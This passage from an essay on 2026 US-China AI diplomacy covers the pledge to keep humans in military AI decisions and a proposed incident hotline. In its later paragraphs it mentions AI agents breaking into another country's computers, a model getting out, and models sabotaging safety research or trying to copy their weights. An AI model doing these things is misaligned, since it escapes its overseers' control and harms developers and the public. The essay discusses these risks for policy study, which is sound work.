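Bessent had larger plans for November. In a speech before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep people in control of them. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as wanting to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that it was not public who would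 staff the channel or what the response to an alert would be.

Bessent said the day after the summit of 19 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". As the American side describes it, this pledge goes beyond the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which concerned nuclear weapons. Trump told NBC that the leaders wanted at least minimal guardrails but had not discussed what they would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

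The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's Chinese-language report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), by Yang and Wang (2026), includes one sentence from Xi on the subject, in which he said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against the safety risks of AI and make sure it always stays under human control. The report mentions neither the military pledge nor the incident channel, and gives no result of any exchange on testing. It says the two sides will draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

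A promise to keep a person involved is extremely hard to check, because a drone whose target a person approved looks the same from outside as one that chose its own. An officer who approves 200 targets an hour is also involved only in name. The pledge may still matter inside each government, where an official who wants to slow down a project can cite it. But like the Biological Weapons Convention, it offers a rival reassurance without evidence that the promise is being kept.

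### Which incidents either side would report

The channel is more promising, because it doesn't require either government to catch the other in a violation. But a government that reports an accident admits a failure and may reveal what its AI can do, so it will send a warning only if it expects silence to be worse. If getting caught hiding an accident is five times as bad for a government as admitting it, the government should report once it thinks the chance of discovery is above 20%.

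The Soviet Union was able to hide the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk for 13 years. It also said nothing about the April 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station until instruments in Sweden detected the radiation two days later. Five months after the explosion, when the Soviet Union already knew that it could not keep such an accident secret, governments adopted a convention that requires early warning of nuclear accidents that might affect other countries.

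Some AI incidents resemble Chernobyl in this respect. A Chinese ministry might well notice if American AI agents broke into its computers, and Washington would want to explain the intrusion quickly, as Johnson explained the aircraft flying towards the *Liberty*. But Johnson knew where his aircraft were, while OpenAI took days to identify its own agents. The channel would therefore also need a rule that companies tell their government at once when a model gets out, and companies would need monitoring good enough to detect it.

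A hotline also needs someone to answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American secretary of defense. The Soviet Union and the United States kept operators at the teleprinters day and night. A hotline for AI needs round-the-clock staff on both sides who understand the technology well enough to judge a warning.

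Other incidents would be invisible to the rival, such as a model sabotaging its developer's safety research or trying and failing to copy its weights. These would probably teach the other country's researchers the most. But a government would expect to lose face and perhaps secrets by reporting such an incident, and if it kept quiet, the incident would probably stay secret. Amodei's embedded evaluators could reveal some of these incidents at American companies. China would need its own evaluators, and both governments would have to let the two groups talk to each other.
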